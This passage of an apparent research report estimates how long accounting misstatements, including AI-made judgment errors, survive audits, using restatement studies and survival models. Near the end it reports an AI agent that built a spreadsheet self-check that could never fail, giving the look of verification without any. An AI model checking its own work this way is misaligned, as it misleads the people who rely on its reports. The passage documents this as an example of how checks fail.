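The Center takes the shorter periods as a sign that company controls are catching errors. That may be partly right, but the average also depends on the mix of restatements. Scholz counted the days from the start of the first misstated quarter to the end of the last, so one misstated quarter counts as about 0.25 years and one misstated year as one year. Suppose restatements that affect only quarterly accounts average half a year and all others average two years. If the quarterly-only share rises from 30% to 46%, the overall average falls from 1.55 to 1.31 years, even though errors that reach an annual report last as long as before.

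Restatements in 2012 covered an average of 1.43 years, and 36% of them affected only quarterly accounts. If those covered half a year on average, the rest covered (1.43 − 0.36 × 0.5) ÷ 0.64, or about 1.95 years. For a year-end judgment such as a valuation allowance, which goes straight into the annual report, two years is probably a better starting point than the headline figures of 1.05 or 1.2 years.

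The share of restatements that reach an annual report is less clear. The Center's 46% implies a share of 54% in 2022, while Ideagen's count puts it in the low 40s among US companies since 2021. The gap may partly reflect the Center's exclusion of 1,155 corrections by SPACs.

Little r restatements cover slightly shorter periods on average than Big R restatements, even though they often correct small errors that have built up over time. Given the 1,352 Big R and 4,441 little r restatements in 2013–2022, the averages in the table imply about 1.39 years for little r, compared with 1.60 for Big R.

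All these durations may understate how long the oldest errors lasted. A company normally restates only the years shown in its current report and adjusts the opening balances for the effect of earlier years, so an error that began six years ago can appear as a three-year restatement.

### Singer and Zhang's 3,465 misstatements

Singer and Zhang provide the most detailed evidence on duration. They started with 9,422 misstatements from 2000 to 2013 in the Audit Analytics database, then removed 451 purely clerical ones, as well as those at financial companies and utilities and those with missing data. The remaining 3,465 should represent judgment errors better than a general sample would, although they still include fraud.

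Of these, 1,216 (35%) affected quarterly reports but never an annual one, so their duration counts as 0. The other 2,249 affected at least one annual report. The average duration was 1.184 annual reports for the whole sample and 1.824 for those 2,249, which is close to the two years estimated above. The median for the whole sample was 1, and a quarter of the misstatements affected two or more annual reports.

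These averages are probably too low, partly because Singer and Zhang kept only cases with one auditor. They removed 2,318 cases in which the company changed auditors during the misstatement. Companies have more time to change auditors during a long misstatement, so this step probably removed many of the longest cases.

The other problem is that long-lasting errors from the last few years had not yet been found. Misstatements that began in 2001 had an average duration of 1.948, compared with 0.615 for those that began in 2012. Singer and Zhang consider the drop in later years mostly mechanical, since an error made in 2012 and found five years later could not be in their data. The same problem affects any recent average, and it will affect early studies of AI-made errors even more, because the first cases available will be those found quickly.

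To find out what makes misstatements last longer, Singer and Zhang used an accelerated failure time model. Engineers use such models to study how long a part lasts before it fails. Here the "failure" is the end of the misstatement. The basic form is:

log T = Xβ + ε

T is the survival time, X is a list of the company's characteristics, β is the list of their weights, and ε is whatever the characteristics do not explain. Because the left side is a logarithm, a one-unit increase in a characteristic multiplies the survival time, lengthening it by about 10.5% if the weight is 0.10 and shortening it by about 9.5% if the weight is −0.10. Singer and Zhang assumed that survival times follow a lognormal distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long.

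Many of their durations were 0, which has no logarithm, so they added 1 to each. The characteristic they cared about most was tenure, the number of years the auditor had served the company when the misstatement began:

log (1 + duration) = a + b × tenure + other characteristics + ε

In the version that groups companies by auditor tenure, Singer and Zhang compare other tenures with those of four to ten years. They calculate that misstatements lasted 9.4% less time when the auditor was in its first three years (a weight of −0.090) and 6.4% longer when it had served 11 years or more (+0.062).

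Those percentages apply to 1 + duration, so the percentage effect on duration itself is larger. At the sample average, 1 + duration is 2.184. Multiplying by e^−0.090 gives about 2.00, so duration falls from 1.18 to 1.00 annual reports. With a relatively new auditor, misstatements therefore last about a fifth of an annual report less on average, which is a useful but small reduction.

Misstatements lasted an average of 1.488 annual reports with long-tenured auditors and 0.923 with short-tenured ones, a gap of about 0.57. Companies that keep an auditor for many years also tend to be larger, older and less likely to lose money. Adjusting for such differences reduces the gap to about 0.33 annual reports.

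Misstatements lasted longer at larger companies and ended sooner at companies that were losing money or restructuring, which is relevant to AI-prepared figures too. Singer and Zhang suggest that weak companies find it harder to conceal misreporting. For honest errors, a likelier reason is that bad results make people re-examine the accounts. The group with the missing $18 million allowance is both large and profitable, so its error would probably last longer than average. Having one of the largest audit firms made no clear difference to how long misstatements lasted.

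### Fraud, honest errors and judgment

In Scholz's report for the Center for Audit Quality, restatements involving fraud covered 2.9 years on average, compared with 1.7 years for other restatements. Scholz could identify fraud only from company filings and SEC enforcement actions, so the second group probably includes some intentional misstatements.

Known fraud accounted for only about 2% of the 10,479 restatements in 2003–2012, so it barely affects the overall average duration of 1.71 years. That average mostly reflects errors that nobody had shown to be deliberate, which makes it more relevant to AI than the Weatherford case.

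No one seems to have reported durations separately for judgment errors and arithmetic errors. Singer and Zhang dropped the clerical cases without reporting how long they lasted, and Audit Analytics sorts restatements mainly by accounting topic. Scholz found that restatements involving revenue, stock compensation, depreciation and capitalization, or contingencies and pensions covered unusually long periods, averaging more than two years in each group. Income tax is not among these topics, which suggests that tax errors were not unusually slow to surface, but Scholz gives no average for tax.

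Several of these topics depend heavily on judgment. To account for a contingency such as a lawsuit, a company has to estimate whether it will lose and how much it will pay. Capitalization, which means recording a cost as an asset instead of an expense, is a classification decision, so the arithmetic is correct either way.

Fraud does not explain why revenue misstatements lasted so long. About 8% of revenue restatements involved known fraud. Even if those averaged 2.9 years, the rest must have averaged more than 1.9 years.

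Stock compensation is a worse comparison because many companies had backdated options, choosing an earlier grant date when the share price was lower. Also, 70% of restatements in 2005 involved more than one accounting issue, so a two-year average for contingencies could partly reflect another error in the same accounts.

In February 2005 the SEC published a letter clarifying the rules on lease accounting. That year, 252 companies' restatements involved leases, about 16% of the total, compared with 6% or less in every other year in the report. The 2005 lease restatements covered more than three years on average.

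The companies had apparently misread or overlooked the same rules, and their auditors had accepted the results year after year. The errors came out when a regulator explained the rules to everyone at once, much as happened with the SPAC warrants in 2021. Most SPACs were new companies, so their errors had not lasted long. The lease errors are a better guide to how long a shared misreading can last at established companies with annual audits. If an AI product misapplied a rule for many customers, the errors could plausibly last three years, but one accounting topic in one year is weak evidence for a forecast.

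### Whether a new auditor finds errors sooner

A new auditor has not approved last year's figures and so has less reason to defend them, but also knows less about the company. Singer and Zhang acknowledge that most earlier studies associated longer tenure with better audits. In one study they cite, reviewers inside a large audit firm rated first-year audits of SEC-registered companies lower than later ones.

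The earlier results are hard to interpret because companies with bad accounts may change auditors more often. Short tenure would then be associated with bad accounting without causing it. Singer and Zhang avoid part of this problem by measuring tenure up to the start of the misstatement, so how long the misstatement lasted cannot have affected tenure. Something else could still influence both tenure and the misstatement's duration, such as managers who rarely change advisers and rarely question their own figures.

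The collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 gave Singer and Zhang a better test. Andersen had been one of the five largest audit firms, and all its clients had to find a new auditor, whatever the state of their accounts. Singer and Zhang identified 87 former clients whose misstatements had begun in 2000 or 2001 and continued past the switch. They matched these with 868 clients of the other large firms that were similar in size, had misstatements that began in the same quarter, and kept the same auditor throughout.

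The former Andersen clients' misstatements lasted 2.977 years on average, about five and a half months less than the other companies' average of 3.434 years. The difference remained after adjustment for company characteristics. Both averages are much higher than 1.184 years because the comparison left out misstatements confined to quarterly reports, and because misstatements from 2000 and 2001 generally lasted longer.

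Some Andersen clients followed their old audit team to its new firm, and a fresh look should help those companies less. Singer and Zhang did not know which clients had done this, so they scored each from 0 to 5 on how likely it was. The effect of the forced change on log (1 + duration) was:

−0.260 + 0.069 × score

That makes 1 + duration about 23% smaller at a score of 0, but the benefit is gone at a score of 4. We would expect this pattern if the benefit came from new people looking at the accounts.

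Another possible explanation is that, after the Enron scandal, the new auditors considered every former Andersen client risky and checked it harder than a normal new client. Singer and Zhang tested this by comparing clients of the Andersen offices involved in well-known scandals with its other clients, and found no significant difference. But only about 16% of the 87 companies, or roughly 14, came from those offices, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. It also cannot rule out that the new auditors were more suspicious of all former Andersen clients.

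Even so, the Andersen comparison is the best evidence that changing auditors causes faster discovery. The size of the effect is less certain for an ordinary change today, when the new auditor has no scandal to worry about.

More recent PCAOB figures show a stronger association between auditor changes and restatements, but provide less evidence about cause. According to *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* (2025), 29% of companies that announced a Big R restatement between 2005 and 2024 had changed auditors in the previous year. Among all companies, an average of 11% changed auditors each year.

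About 3% of companies announced a Big R restatement in a typical year. Together, these rates imply that roughly 8% of companies that had changed auditors announced one within a year (0.03 × 0.29 ÷ 0.11), compared with about 2.4% of companies that had not. The new auditor may have found the error, but the old one may also have resigned over an accounting dispute, or the company's troubles may have led to both events. Ideagen's *Restatements and their ripple effects insights* similarly reports that 25% of restating companies in 2023 changed auditors in the year of the restatement, compared with 11% of the others. This is even weaker evidence because it can include companies that dismissed their auditor after the error came out.

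A US company can keep the same auditor for decades. The European Union generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, but Congress blocked a similar proposal by the PCAOB in 2013. Singer and Zhang found that each extra year with the same auditor made misstatements last about 2% longer during the first ten years and made no measurable difference after that. If they are right, a new auditor loses most of its advantage in finding misstatements sooner before the EU rule requires a change.

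### Disclosed weaknesses and closer monitoring

Misstatements also end sooner at companies that disclose weak internal controls. *Internal control material weakness disclosure and misstatement duration* (Mao and Ye, 2023) examined 1,939 restatements of misstatements from 2003 to 2015. Misstatements were shorter when the company disclosed a material weakness while its accounts were still wrong, and shorter still when it disclosed more weaknesses. The association was stronger for intentional misstatements.

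Mao and Ye found that disclosing a weakness was associated with shorter misstatements. Chance alone would produce the opposite pattern, because a longer misstatement gives a company more annual reports in which to disclose a weakness.

Their result still does not establish that disclosure speeds up discovery. A company may report a weakness because it has already begun to find the error, in which case the restatement would soon have followed anyway. Companies that disclose weaknesses may also be more careful in other ways. Disclosure plausibly helps, because it shows the auditor and investors where to look. At Weatherford, for example, a newly identified weakness in tax controls led to the reconciliation that exposed the fraud.

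Hirschey and colleagues studied a different interval, from the end of the misstated period to the announcement. Their sample covered accounting irregularities, which are closer to fraud than to honest error. The interval was shorter at companies with a large audit firm, an independent board and more analysts following the shares. Singer and Zhang found no clear effect of large audit firms, but both findings can hold, because a large firm may help a company announce an old problem sooner without stopping an error from being repeated.

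They found no evidence that the size or direction of a restatement's effect on earnings was related to how quickly companies detected the error. Even a large error can look normal if the resulting figure fits what people expect, as the group's 21% tax rate does.

Companies that replaced their chief executive, finance chief or auditor after the announcement also had shorter detection periods. The replacements came too late to have caused the faster detection. More likely, both reflect boards that generally act quickly on problems.

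Regulation may also have sped up detection. In an earlier version of the work, *The Effect of Restatement Detection Speed on Reporting Credibility*, Hirschey, Smith and Wilson (2013) reported that irregularities were detected faster after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, consistent with more intensive auditing. The published version cautions that auditing standards and stock exchange rules changed around the same time, so their effects cannot be separated. Singer and Zhang found that the link between long auditor tenure and long-lasting misstatements was about half as strong after 2002.

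### From discovery to corrected figures

Once a company discovers an error, investors usually learn of it within days, but the corrected figures can take months. In the cases Schmidt and Wilkins studied, companies filed their first warning an average of 3.45 days after discovery. The median delay before the corrected figures was 52.5 days, but a few very slow cases raised the average to about 92. Seven companies never published the details, and Schmidt and Wilkins counted each of those delays as 365 days.

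The delay varied by topic, averaging about 41 days for lease corrections, about 73 for tax, 107 for revenue, and about 128 for receivables, investments or cash. Lease corrections may have been quick because so many companies were making the same one after the SEC's letter. The tax average is based on only 24 recorded issues, so it could easily be off by several weeks.

An earlier study by Badertscher and Burks, cited by Schmidt and Wilkins, found that long delays were uncommon across restatements in general.

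Delays were about 38% shorter when the head of the audit committee had worked in accounting. *Auditor monitoring and restatement dark period* found longer delays at companies whose auditors had put in abnormally high effort. Hard cases probably require more work, so this does not mean the extra effort caused the delay.

In 32% of the cases in Schmidt and Wilkins' sample, the company discovered the error within 90 days after its year-end, when most of the annual audit takes place. About 25% would fall in that window if discoveries were spread evenly through the year. At least in these difficult cases, then, companies found errors only slightly more often during audit season than during the rest of the year.

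## Misstatements that are never corrected

The average durations in the restatement record cover only errors that companies corrected publicly. An error enters the record if someone finds it and the company decides it is worth correcting and discloses the correction. The record therefore cannot show how many other errors there are or how long they last.

### What a restatement rate leaves out

About 4% of the US companies listed on the two main stock exchanges restate their earnings each year, according to Zakolyukina (2018), in *How Common Are Intentional GAAP Violations?* It is tempting to conclude that misstatements are rare, but the restatement rate is the product of two unknown numbers:

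restatement rate = share of companies with a misstatement × chance that a misstatement leads to a restatement

As Zakolyukina points out, a 4% rate could mean that 4% of companies misstate their earnings and all of them get caught, or that every company does and only 4% get caught. For 1,000 companies, all of these combinations produce 40 restatements:

| Companies with a misstatement | Chance of a restatement | Restatements | Misstatements left uncorrected |
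|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 40 | 0 |
| 80 | 50% | 40 | 40 |
| 200 | 20% | 40 | 160 |
| 1,000 | 4% | 40 | 960 |

A change in the restatement rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose AI raised the number of misstated companies from 80 to 150, but its errors were so plausible that the chance of each misstated company issuing a restatement fell from 50% to 20%. Restatements would drop from 40 to 30, and the accounts would appear to have improved.

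Other records of bad accounting are also incomplete. Dechow (2011) notes that samples based on shareholder lawsuits tend to include companies whose share prices fell sharply, while samples based on restatements tend to include mistakes that may be unintentional. Restatements are therefore the better comparison for AI errors.

Restatement announcements are also unreliable about who found the error. Correia, Laporte and McNichols (2025), in *Giving Credit Where It's Due*, used language models to read announcements of Big R restatements and compared them with the SEC's comment letters and investigations. They found a large gap between how often companies credited the SEC with finding the misstatement and how often the SEC seemed to have found it. It would therefore be risky to use companies' disclosures to estimate how well each check works.

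### Options backdating

The best way around the selection problem is to find misstatements that outsiders can identify without the company's help. Curtis, Donelson and Hopkins (2018), in *Revealing Corporate Financial Misreporting*, did this with stock options, which let an executive buy shares later at a fixed price. Under the accounting rules of the time, a company that set this price below the market price on the day of the grant had to record the difference as an expense. Some companies avoided recording it by backdating their options, which means claiming to have granted them on an earlier day when the share price was lower. If the shares traded at $30 and the company picked a day when they had traded at $20, it would leave out $10 million of expense on a grant of one million options.

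Researchers can find signs of this kind of cheating by comparing grant dates with public share prices. If a company's grants repeatedly fall just after a drop in the share price and just before a rise, the timing is unlikely to be luck. Researchers can also estimate the missing expense from the share prices and the number of options, and compare it with the company's profit to judge whether the misstatement was material.

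Of the companies that had materially misstated their earnings with 95% probability, only 11.5% later restated. At 99% probability, the figure was 16.1%.

Boards had good reason to look for the problem. The Wall Street Journal exposed the backdating of stock options in 2006, and the SEC devoted a lot of resources to prosecuting it, according to the Darden School of Business. Curtis and colleagues argue that the extensive press coverage put boards on notice of a significant risk of misstatement. The study covered grants made from 1996 to August 2002, so even the most recent were more than three years old by 2006.

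Some of the companies may have been innocent, since the evidence against them was statistical. A stricter test should flag fewer innocent companies, which may partly explain why the 99% group restated more often. But the presence of innocent companies is unlikely to change the conclusion. Even if a third of the 99% group had done nothing wrong and none of that third restated, only about 24% of the guilty companies would have restated (16.1% ÷ 0.67). A few boards may also have investigated and decided in good faith that the amounts were too small to matter.

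Larger companies and those with more independent directors were more likely to restate, although independent directors made less difference if they had joined during the chief executive's term. Companies were also more likely to restate if the finance chief in office when the scandal broke had not held the job during the backdating, but a change of chief executive made no such difference. Directors had a personal reason to stay quiet. In follow-up research described by Darden, they were more likely to lose their seats if the company restated than if it showed strong signs of backdating and did not restate.

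Curtis and colleagues also followed 503 companies that appeared to have backdated materially. Those that restated for backdating were more likely to issue unrelated restatements and report material weaknesses. The researchers attribute this to openness rather than worse accounting. If they are right, a company with a clean record may just be less willing to disclose its problems.

The researchers point out that most misreporting is probably easier to conceal than backdating. But a company that finds an AI error has less to be ashamed of than one that falsified dates, so it should be more willing to correct the error. The 11.5% and 16.1% figures are therefore poor estimates of how often companies would correct AI errors they knew about. They mainly show that a warning to the board does not guarantee a correction.

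### Estimating errors and detection separately

Most studies of restatements use a statistical model that predicts which companies will restate. Such a model can mislead when the same characteristic affects both errors and detection. Suppose companies with a strong auditor misstate their accounts 10% of the time and are caught in half of those cases, while companies with a weak auditor misstate 20% of the time and are caught in a quarter of them. Both groups restate at a rate of 5%, so an ordinary model would show no effect of auditor quality. Yet the weak auditors' clients misstate twice as often and are three times as likely to have an uncorrected misstatement (15% compared with 5%).

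Barton, Burnett and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Separating the Probability of Committing and Detecting Misstatements*, recommend a bivariate probit model with partial observability. It has one equation for whether a company misstates and another for whether anyone detects it, and researchers see a restatement only when both happen. In its usual form, the probability of a restatement is:

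P(restatement) = Φ₂(Xβ, Zγ, ρ)

X contains the characteristics that affect whether the company misstates, such as pressure to meet an earnings target, and β contains their weights. Z and γ are the corresponding characteristics and weights for detection. Φ₂ is the joint normal distribution, which gives the probability that both events happen, and ρ measures how strongly the unexplained parts of the two equations move together. If ρ is zero, the formula reduces to the chance of a misstatement multiplied by the chance of detection.

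A model that estimates the probability of a misstatement separately from the probability of its detection could show that strong auditors both reduce misstatements and increase detection. In an ordinary model, these two effects would cancel out. Barton and colleagues re-examined three earlier restatement studies this way and concluded that separating the two probabilities was important. A characteristic that earlier researchers linked to misstatements may instead be linked to detection.

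The same problem affects software that learns to spot bad accounts from known cases. *Detection-Controlled Prediction of Accounting Irregularities*, a conference paper, applied a similar model to channel stuffing, in which a company records sales early by shipping customers more than they need. Software that learns only from detected cases partly learns what detected cases look like, so it may miss the kinds of error that people have always missed.

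Separating how often companies misstate from how often misstatements are detected depends on assumptions, because nobody observes the undetected ones. Researchers usually need at least one characteristic that affects detection but not misstatement, or the reverse, and such characteristics are hard to find. For example, a busy SEC office might detect fewer errors, but companies that know it is busy might also take more risks.

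### Zakolyukina's estimate

Zakolyukina modeled a chief executive whose pay depends on the share price and who chooses each year whether to misstate earnings and by how much. Misstating raises the share price but leads to a penalty if someone detects the misstatement and the company restates. Zakolyukina then estimated the detection rate and penalty that best reproduced the restatements, pay and share prices of a large sample of US companies from 2003 to 2010.

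For misstated revenue, the estimated chance of detection was 2.95% a year. Over five years, that adds up to:

1 − (1 − 0.0295)⁵ = 13.9%

Because the risk is so low, chief executives often gain by cheating, and the model implies that 60% of them misstated earnings at least once. Most of these misstatements were probably small, since they raised the share prices of the companies involved by about 2% on average.

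The result relies heavily on the assumption that chief executives weigh the costs and benefits as the model describes. If many are simply honest, the model could wrongly treat them as lacking opportunity, or misestimate the risk of detection. Zakolyukina also had to decide which restatements were intentional, and assumed that those for serious problems such as revenue errors were more likely to be. Dyck, Morse and Zingales, whose own estimate follows, quote quite different figures from the same research (73% of chief executives and a detection likelihood of 0.06), so the exact numbers are not very reliable.

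The 2.95% figure is a particularly poor guide to AI errors. An executive who wants to avoid detection can keep a misstatement small and choose an account that few people check, but when an AI system overlooks an $18 million allowance, the size of the error was not chosen to escape notice.

### What Andersen's former clients revealed

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which Singer and Zhang also studied, to estimate how many misstatements normally stay hidden. After the Enron scandal, investors, journalists and new auditors looked closely at the accounts of Andersen's former clients. If this scrutiny exposed many more problems at these companies than at others, the others probably had similar problems that nobody had found.

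The calculation uses two assumptions. Before the collapse, Andersen's clients were as likely as other companies to have misstated their accounts. Afterwards, the extra scrutiny exposed every misstatement at the former Andersen clients. The normal chance of detection is then:

detection likelihood = rate of revealed misstatements at other companies ÷ rate at former Andersen clients

Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted misstatements that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Their results imply that about 14.4% of the former Andersen clients restated for something more serious than a clerical error, compared with 4.9% of the others. Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives a detection likelihood of 0.34.

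| Type of case | Detection likelihood |
|---|---|
| Securities fraud detected by an auditor | 0.29 |
| Restatements, excluding clerical errors | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud of all kinds | 0.47 |
| SEC accounting enforcement cases | 0.52 |

Dyck and colleagues trust the estimates for auditor-detected fraud and restatements most, because a new auditor was more likely to expose those cases than, for example, a secret price-fixing agreement. Combining the two gives a detection rate of 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. In an average year from 1998 to 2005, about 13.5% of large companies had misstated accounts that they later restated. Dividing that share by 0.33 gives an estimated 41% of large companies with misstated accounts, including those never corrected. They caution that many of these misstatements may have been inconsequential. They estimate that securities fraud occurs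 at 10% of large companies a year.

If Andersen's clients had worse accounts to begin with, the estimated detection likelihood would be too low. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998–2000 and found no significant sign that Andersen's clients were worse. A somewhat larger share of Andersen's clients had accounts that were later restated (16.4%, compared with 13.7% in the other group). Even if that difference was real and not a result of the later scrutiny, correcting for it would raise the estimate only from 0.34 to about 0.40.

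The estimated detection likelihood of 0.34 is based on the assumption that scrutiny exposed every misstatement, which the researchers acknowledge is almost certainly false. About a quarter of the former clients kept their old audit partner, who had moved to the new firm. If any misstatements survived the scrutiny, the true likelihood is lower than 0.34.

The count stopped after about two years, so it can't show whether the other companies' errors stayed hidden for good or just took longer to surface. Some of the extra discoveries at former Andersen clients may simply have come earlier, since Singer and Zhang found that misstatements ended sooner at those companies. But if scrutiny had only brought discoveries forward, former Andersen clients should have had noticeably fewer restatements in the following years. The two groups restated at similar rates from 2004 to 2006, which suggests that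 many of the extra discoveries would otherwise not have happened.

The 0.34 estimate for restatements is probably the most relevant to AI. It covers misapplied accounting rules, intentional or not, and excludes clerical errors. But it mostly describes companies before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 took full effect, and detection may have improved since. People looking for large frauds like Enron's may also have paid little attention to items such as a foreign subsidiary's valuation allowance, so the detection rate for tax judgments could have been lower.

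### When nobody is hiding the error

Most of this evidence involves people who wanted to conceal something, and their efforts seem to have delayed detection. Black, Nilsson and colleagues (2018), in *Information Production, Misconduct Effort, and the Duration of Financial Misrepresentation*, studied 928 cases from SEC enforcement actions between 1982 and 2012. Misconduct lasted longer when it affected more areas of the accounts and so took more work to keep consistent. Cases that began in the first quarter, when managers had the most time to prepare for the annual audit, lasted over five quarters longer than other cases. The sample includes only exposed misconduct, but the researchers think the same factors probably matter for misconduct that was never exposed.

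An AI error should be easier to find than deliberate misconduct in one respect, because nobody is misleading the auditor or moving the amount between subsidiaries. But when misconduct is deliberate, at least one person knows about it and can report it. Black and colleagues cite an earlier study of 216 alleged frauds in which employees exposed 17% of the cases, more than any other group, while auditors exposed 10.5%. If an AI system leaves out an allowance and the tax manager believes its memo, no employee knows there is anything to report.

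Honest human errors are a closer match. In a letter to the SEC, Fang (2021) summarized a study of US companies from 1996 to 2005, in which unintentional misstatements affected 2.75% of company quarters and intentional ones 1.21%. Fang considers these figures too low, because many errors go unnoticed or are corrected without disclosure. The split between the two types is also uncertain, because the study treated a misstatement as intentional if there was evidence such as a fraud investigation. Some undetected fraud was therefore probably counted as honest error.

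The same study found more errors at companies with more items in their accounts and in areas with complex rules, such as mergers and leases. Income tax rules are similarly complex, and companies may be especially keen to use AI for that kind of work.

A company is therefore probably more likely to correct an AI error than a fraud once someone finds it, but it is less clear that anyone will. Backdating became public because journalists and researchers recognized the same pattern at many companies, which they could not do with an isolated misjudgment about one subsidiary.

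### Errors that reverse

Some errors disappear without anyone correcting them. If a company records a January sale in December, its profit is too high in one year and too low by the same amount in the next. After that, the balance sheet is right again.

The missing allowance could end the same way if the group closes the foreign subsidiary two years after the subsidiary lost its main customer, and only then writes off the deferred tax asset, which by that point has grown to $22.2 million.

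| Year | Correct charge | Charge recorded | Error in net income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer leaves | $18.0m | $0 | $18.0m too high |
| Following year | $4.2m | $0 | $4.2m too high |
| Subsidiary closes | $0 | $22.2m | $22.2m too low |
| Total | $22.2m | $22.2m | $0 |

By the end of the third year, the asset is gone and the total charge is correct, so anyone who checked the closing balance would find nothing wrong. The closure also provides a convincing reason for the charge, so the finance team would probably record it as an ordinary loss or a change in estimate. The error would go undetected, and all three years of published accounts would stay wrong, unless someone asked whether the group should have recorded the charge two years earlier.

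A lucky outcome can hide a bad judgment even more completely. If the subsidiary unexpectedly found a new customer and used its losses, the decision to record no allowance would look right, even though the evidence at the time did not support it.

Restatement data may make errors look more persistent than they are. Moon, Shipman and colleagues (2021), in *On Controlling for Misstatement Risk*, examined 48,738 annual observations of companies from 2004 to 2017. When a company had misstated one year's accounts and did not announce a restatement during the next year, the next year's accounts were also wrong in 96% of cases. But the sample counts only errors that companies eventually restated, so it would miss an error that reversed after one year without anyone noticing.

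In 17% of cases, a company that announced a restatement later restated its accounts for the year of the announcement too, so finding one error does not mean that the rest of the accounts are right.

Reversing errors also make average durations hard to interpret. Suppose every error affects three annual reports and then reverses, and companies restate only if someone finds the error before it reverses. The table shows what restatement data would contain at three rates of discovery. An error found after its first annual report counts as lasting one year.

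| Chance of discovery each year | Share of errors ever found | Average duration of those found |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 1.6 years |
| 10% | 27% | 1.9 years |
| 3% | 9% | 2.0 years |

The average duration hardly changes, even though the share of errors found falls from 88% to 9%. Real errors do not all reverse after three years, so these figures are only an illustration. But the roughly two-year average for restatements that reach an annual report could occur even if checks caught only a small minority of errors.

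## Estimating how long an AI judgment error would survive

No one appears to have published a model or test that follows an AI-made accounting error through a series of checks. The closest work either examines one check at a time or estimates how much human misreporting stays hidden. Zakolyukina estimated how much deliberate misstatement goes undetected. In *The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation*, Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues (2020) built a model from enforcement cases which implies that 22.3% of listed companies were misrepresenting their finances. An estimate for AI errors has to combine the restatement record with much guesswork.

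### Multiplying the checks

Suppose an error faces n checks, and check k finds a surviving error with probability pₖ. The error gets past that check with probability 1 − pₖ. If the checks are independent, the chance of getting past all of them is the product:

survival = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Three checks that find 50%, 30% and 20% of errors would let through 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 28%. Together they stop almost three-quarters of the errors, though none finds more than half on its own.

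An error that a check finds still survives until someone corrects it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI review of US food-assistance payments. In its main case, AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect and human reviewers correct 80% of those, so 64% of the detectable errors are removed. The rates below count an error as found only if someone also corrects it.

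### Starting values from past restatements

About 35% of the misstatements that Singer and Zhang studied never reached an annual report, and the rest affected 1.824 annual reports on average. Suppose an error in one annual report has a constant chance p of being gone by the next. The average number of reports it affects is then:

1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p

Setting this equal to 1.824 gives p = 0.55, or about 55% a year. This rate covers everything that happens between one annual report and the next, including the company's own reviews, the quarterly reviews, the tax return and the next audit, so it is not the detection rate of an audit alone.

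The assumption of a constant rate is crude but fits the data fairly well. Together with the 35%, it implies a median duration of 1 annual report, a 25th percentile of 0 and a 75th percentile of 2, the same values Singer and Zhang report. It also implies a standard deviation of 1.32, compared with 1.25 in their sample.

The 55% rate is probably too high because the sample ended before long-lasting errors from its later years could come to light. Misstatements that began in 2000 or 2001 and reached an annual report affected an average of 2.680 reports, which implies a rate of 37% a year. Some of that gap may reflect better auditing after 2002. After three years, 9% of errors would remain at the 55% rate, compared with 25% at the 37% rate.

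A bigger problem is that the sample leaves out errors nobody ever found, so both rates overstate detection for errors in general.

The 35% figure also doesn't apply well to year-end judgments, because it describes errors that began in quarterly accounts, whereas a year-end valuation allowance goes straight into the annual report. If a reviewer or auditor catches a mistake in the draft, it never becomes a misstatement and leaves no public record, so the chance of catching it at that stage has to be assumed.

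### Errors that every check misses

The product formula also assumes that getting past one check has no bearing on getting past the next. That is unrealistic if every reviewer reads the same memo. Suppose a share q of errors is invisible to all the checks. Survival becomes:

survival = q + (1 − q) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The table uses p = 0.55 for each annual round of checks.

| Annual rounds | q = 0 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.3 |
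|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 28% | 44% |
| 3 | 9% | 18% | 36% |
| 5 | 2% | 12% | 31% |
| 10 | Under 0.1% | 10% | 30% |

Each extra round shrinks only the second term, so survival can never fall below q. Invisible errors also make up a growing share of the survivors. With q at 0.3, they account for 82% of the errors left after three rounds, and the chance that a fourth round finds a given survivor is about 10% rather than 55%. A figure that has passed three audits may therefore be no safer from this kind of error than one that has passed two.

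AI systems that repeat a task tend to fail on the same cases. In *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026), AI models completed 45 audit workpapers for synthetic companies, eight times each. Claude Opus 5.5 got a workpaper fully right, by the test's criteria, in 69% of single attempts. If its failures had been independent, all eight attempts would have failed on fewer than one workpaper in 10,000. In fact, all eight failed on 13% of them. The test covered preparing workpapers, not reviewing them, but repeated reviews would also catch fewer errors than independent ones if the reviewer kept failing on the same cases.

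Using different systems helps much more than rerunning the same one, though some errors still get through. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran 11 AI systems on them. The best system caught 71 and all of them together caught 93, while running the same model three times found nothing new. If the systems had missed errors independently of one another, their individual scores imply that together they would have caught essentially all 100.

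All seven errors that escaped detection were omissions. Litvak deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. The missing $18 million allowance is also an omission, and nothing on the page looks wrong.

The checks that AI agents build into their own work may not help with such errors. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest values from those years. The check could not fail, because an average always lies within that range.

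A value of 0.3 for q in accounting judgments is a guess that lies between two estimates. Litvak's test suggests 7%, but it used 11 different AI systems, a more varied set of reviewers than most provisions get. Dyck and colleagues estimate that only about a third of misstatements normally come to light, which would put q near two-thirds. Their figure includes deliberate misstatements, and errors that someone noticed but chose not to correct.

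### Detection depends on effort

The pₖ are not fixed either, because people check less when they expect fewer errors. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a single check as a search in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is:

1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here κ is the average time it takes to find an existing error. If κ is 5 minutes, a 5-minute check finds 63% of errors and a 10-minute check finds 86%.

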